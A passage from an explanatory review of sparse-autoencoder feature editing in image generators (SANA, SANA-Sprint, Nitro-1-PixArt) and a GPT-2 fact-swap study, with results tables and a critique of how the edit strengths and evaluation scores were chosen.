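| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 | 160.9 | 160.1 | 147.4 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 52.2 | 59.5 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 221.7 | 238.5 | 219.2 |

The contrastive search improved the target region for every autoencoder in all three generators. On average, its single feature achieved 69 to 82 per cent of the dense direction's gain. Changing colours and patterns was fairly easy, while changing shape or state, such as opening an umbrella, was harder.

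Results outside the target region were mixed. Compared with the direct search, the contrastive search reduced unwanted change for 8 of the 15 autoencoders in SANA-Sprint, 14 in Nitro-1-PixArt and none in SANA. The edit is applied only inside the region, but later layers pass information between positions, so its effects can spread. Xu and colleagues suggest that the patches that activate a feature show what it is about, but how far an edit spreads depends on the feature's decoder direction. In SANA-Sprint and SANA, editing with a single sparse feature gave a smaller gain and more change outside the region than editing with a dense mixture of activations.

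Again, good reconstruction did not guarantee usable features. One autoencoder in an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97 per cent of the variance while using only about 280 of its features, or 1.5 per cent. In SANA-Sprint, the autoencoder with the weakest contrastive gain (25.6) explained more of the variance than the one with the strongest (33.4), at 96.7 per cent compared with 94.6 per cent. The weaker one had only 2,255 features with enough example patches to search, while the stronger one had 15,754. But in Nitro-1-PixArt, autoencoders with more searchable features tended to do worse, after leaving out the three with the fewest.

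### Choosing the best strength for each case

The gains in the table depend on how Xu and colleagues chose the strength of each edit. They tried ten strengths for every case and kept the one with the highest target score. They used SigLIP 2 scores to find the feature, choose the strength and measure the final result, so any quirk in the scoring could favour an edit at all three steps.

Keeping only the best of ten scores for each direction also inflates the results. Suppose a direction had no real effect and its ten scores varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 10 thousandths. The best would average about 15 thousandths, close to the smallest gain in the study, 13.8. Real scores for one direction at different strengths are correlated, so the inflation is probably smaller, but it can't be measured from the benchmark, which includes no randomly chosen features. The dense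 direction had the same advantage, so the comparison is fairer but still biased. If chance added 5 thousandths to both gains, the contrastive search's share of the dense gain in SANA-Sprint would fall from 79 to 76 per cent after correction.

The rule also ignores damage outside the region except to break ties. In one example, doubling the strength brought no further gain in the target but nearly doubled the change elsewhere. An experimenter could choose the strength on one set of cases and report results on another, or plot both measurements at every strength.

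A second experiment in the paper has the control that the benchmark lacks. The researchers tried to remove ten artistic styles by changing the value of one feature per style in the code and keeping the residual. As a control, they applied the edit for a different style.

| Generator | Style no longer recognised: matching feature | Style no longer recognised: another style's feature |
|---|---|---|
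| SANA-Sprint | 53.8% | 3.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 44.0% | 1.2% |

The style classifier misses 3.5 and 1.2 per cent of the unedited pictures, so the wrong features had no measurable effect on average. The matching features had a specific but incomplete effect. In SANA-Sprint, the edit worked well on mosaics and hardly at all on neon lines. The researchers used these results to choose the best of 15 autoencoders for each generator, and required at least 90 per cent accuracy on other styles and on objects, so the figures for the matching features are somewhat inflated.

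### A comparison from a language model

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, ran a similar test in which every edit has one correct answer, using GPT-2, a small language model. They taught the model facts about 1,000 invented people. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations, first without labels and then with six features reserved for six kinds of fact, such as a person's university or birth date. In the swap test, they might ask where someone studied but add the decoder direction for the person's main subject. The swap succeeds only if the model names that person's main subject. The table compares two of the model's layers.

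| Layer | Reconstruction error | Correct feature is most active | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000065 | 24% | 4% |
| 6 | 0.074 | 100% | 85% |

Guessing would find the correct feature 17 per cent of the time, so layer 0 had almost no usable features for these facts, even though its reconstruction error was about 1,100 times lower. That ratio exaggerates the difference in quality, because activations differ in scale from layer to layer. Even so, choosing the layer with the lower reconstruction error would have meant choosing the one where the edits fail.

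Leaving out parts of the training showed that how well the features indicate the correct answer can be a poor guide to how well swapping them changes the answer, and vice versa. One part of the training discourages the reserved features from overlapping with the other 10,000. Without it, the correct feature was still the most active for 69 per cent of questions in new wordings, but only 5 per cent of swaps worked. Another part trains the reserved features to predict the answers. Without that part, the most active feature was correct no more often than chance, but 72 per cent of swaps worked at a very high strength.

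At layer 6, swap success rose from 0.54 at a strength of 1 to 0.85 at 2, then fell to 0.23 at 10. Yang and colleagues also looked at the model's answers when a swap failed. At a strength of 10, 83 per cent of these were the right kind of answer, such as "Geography" for someone who had studied physical therapy, compared with 75 per cent at a strength of 2. They suggest that stronger edits move the model more reliably to the right kind of answer. But swaps failed five times as often at a strength of 10, and across all swaps, including successful ones, the share of answers that were the right kind fell from 96 per cent at a strength of 2 to 87 per cent at 10.
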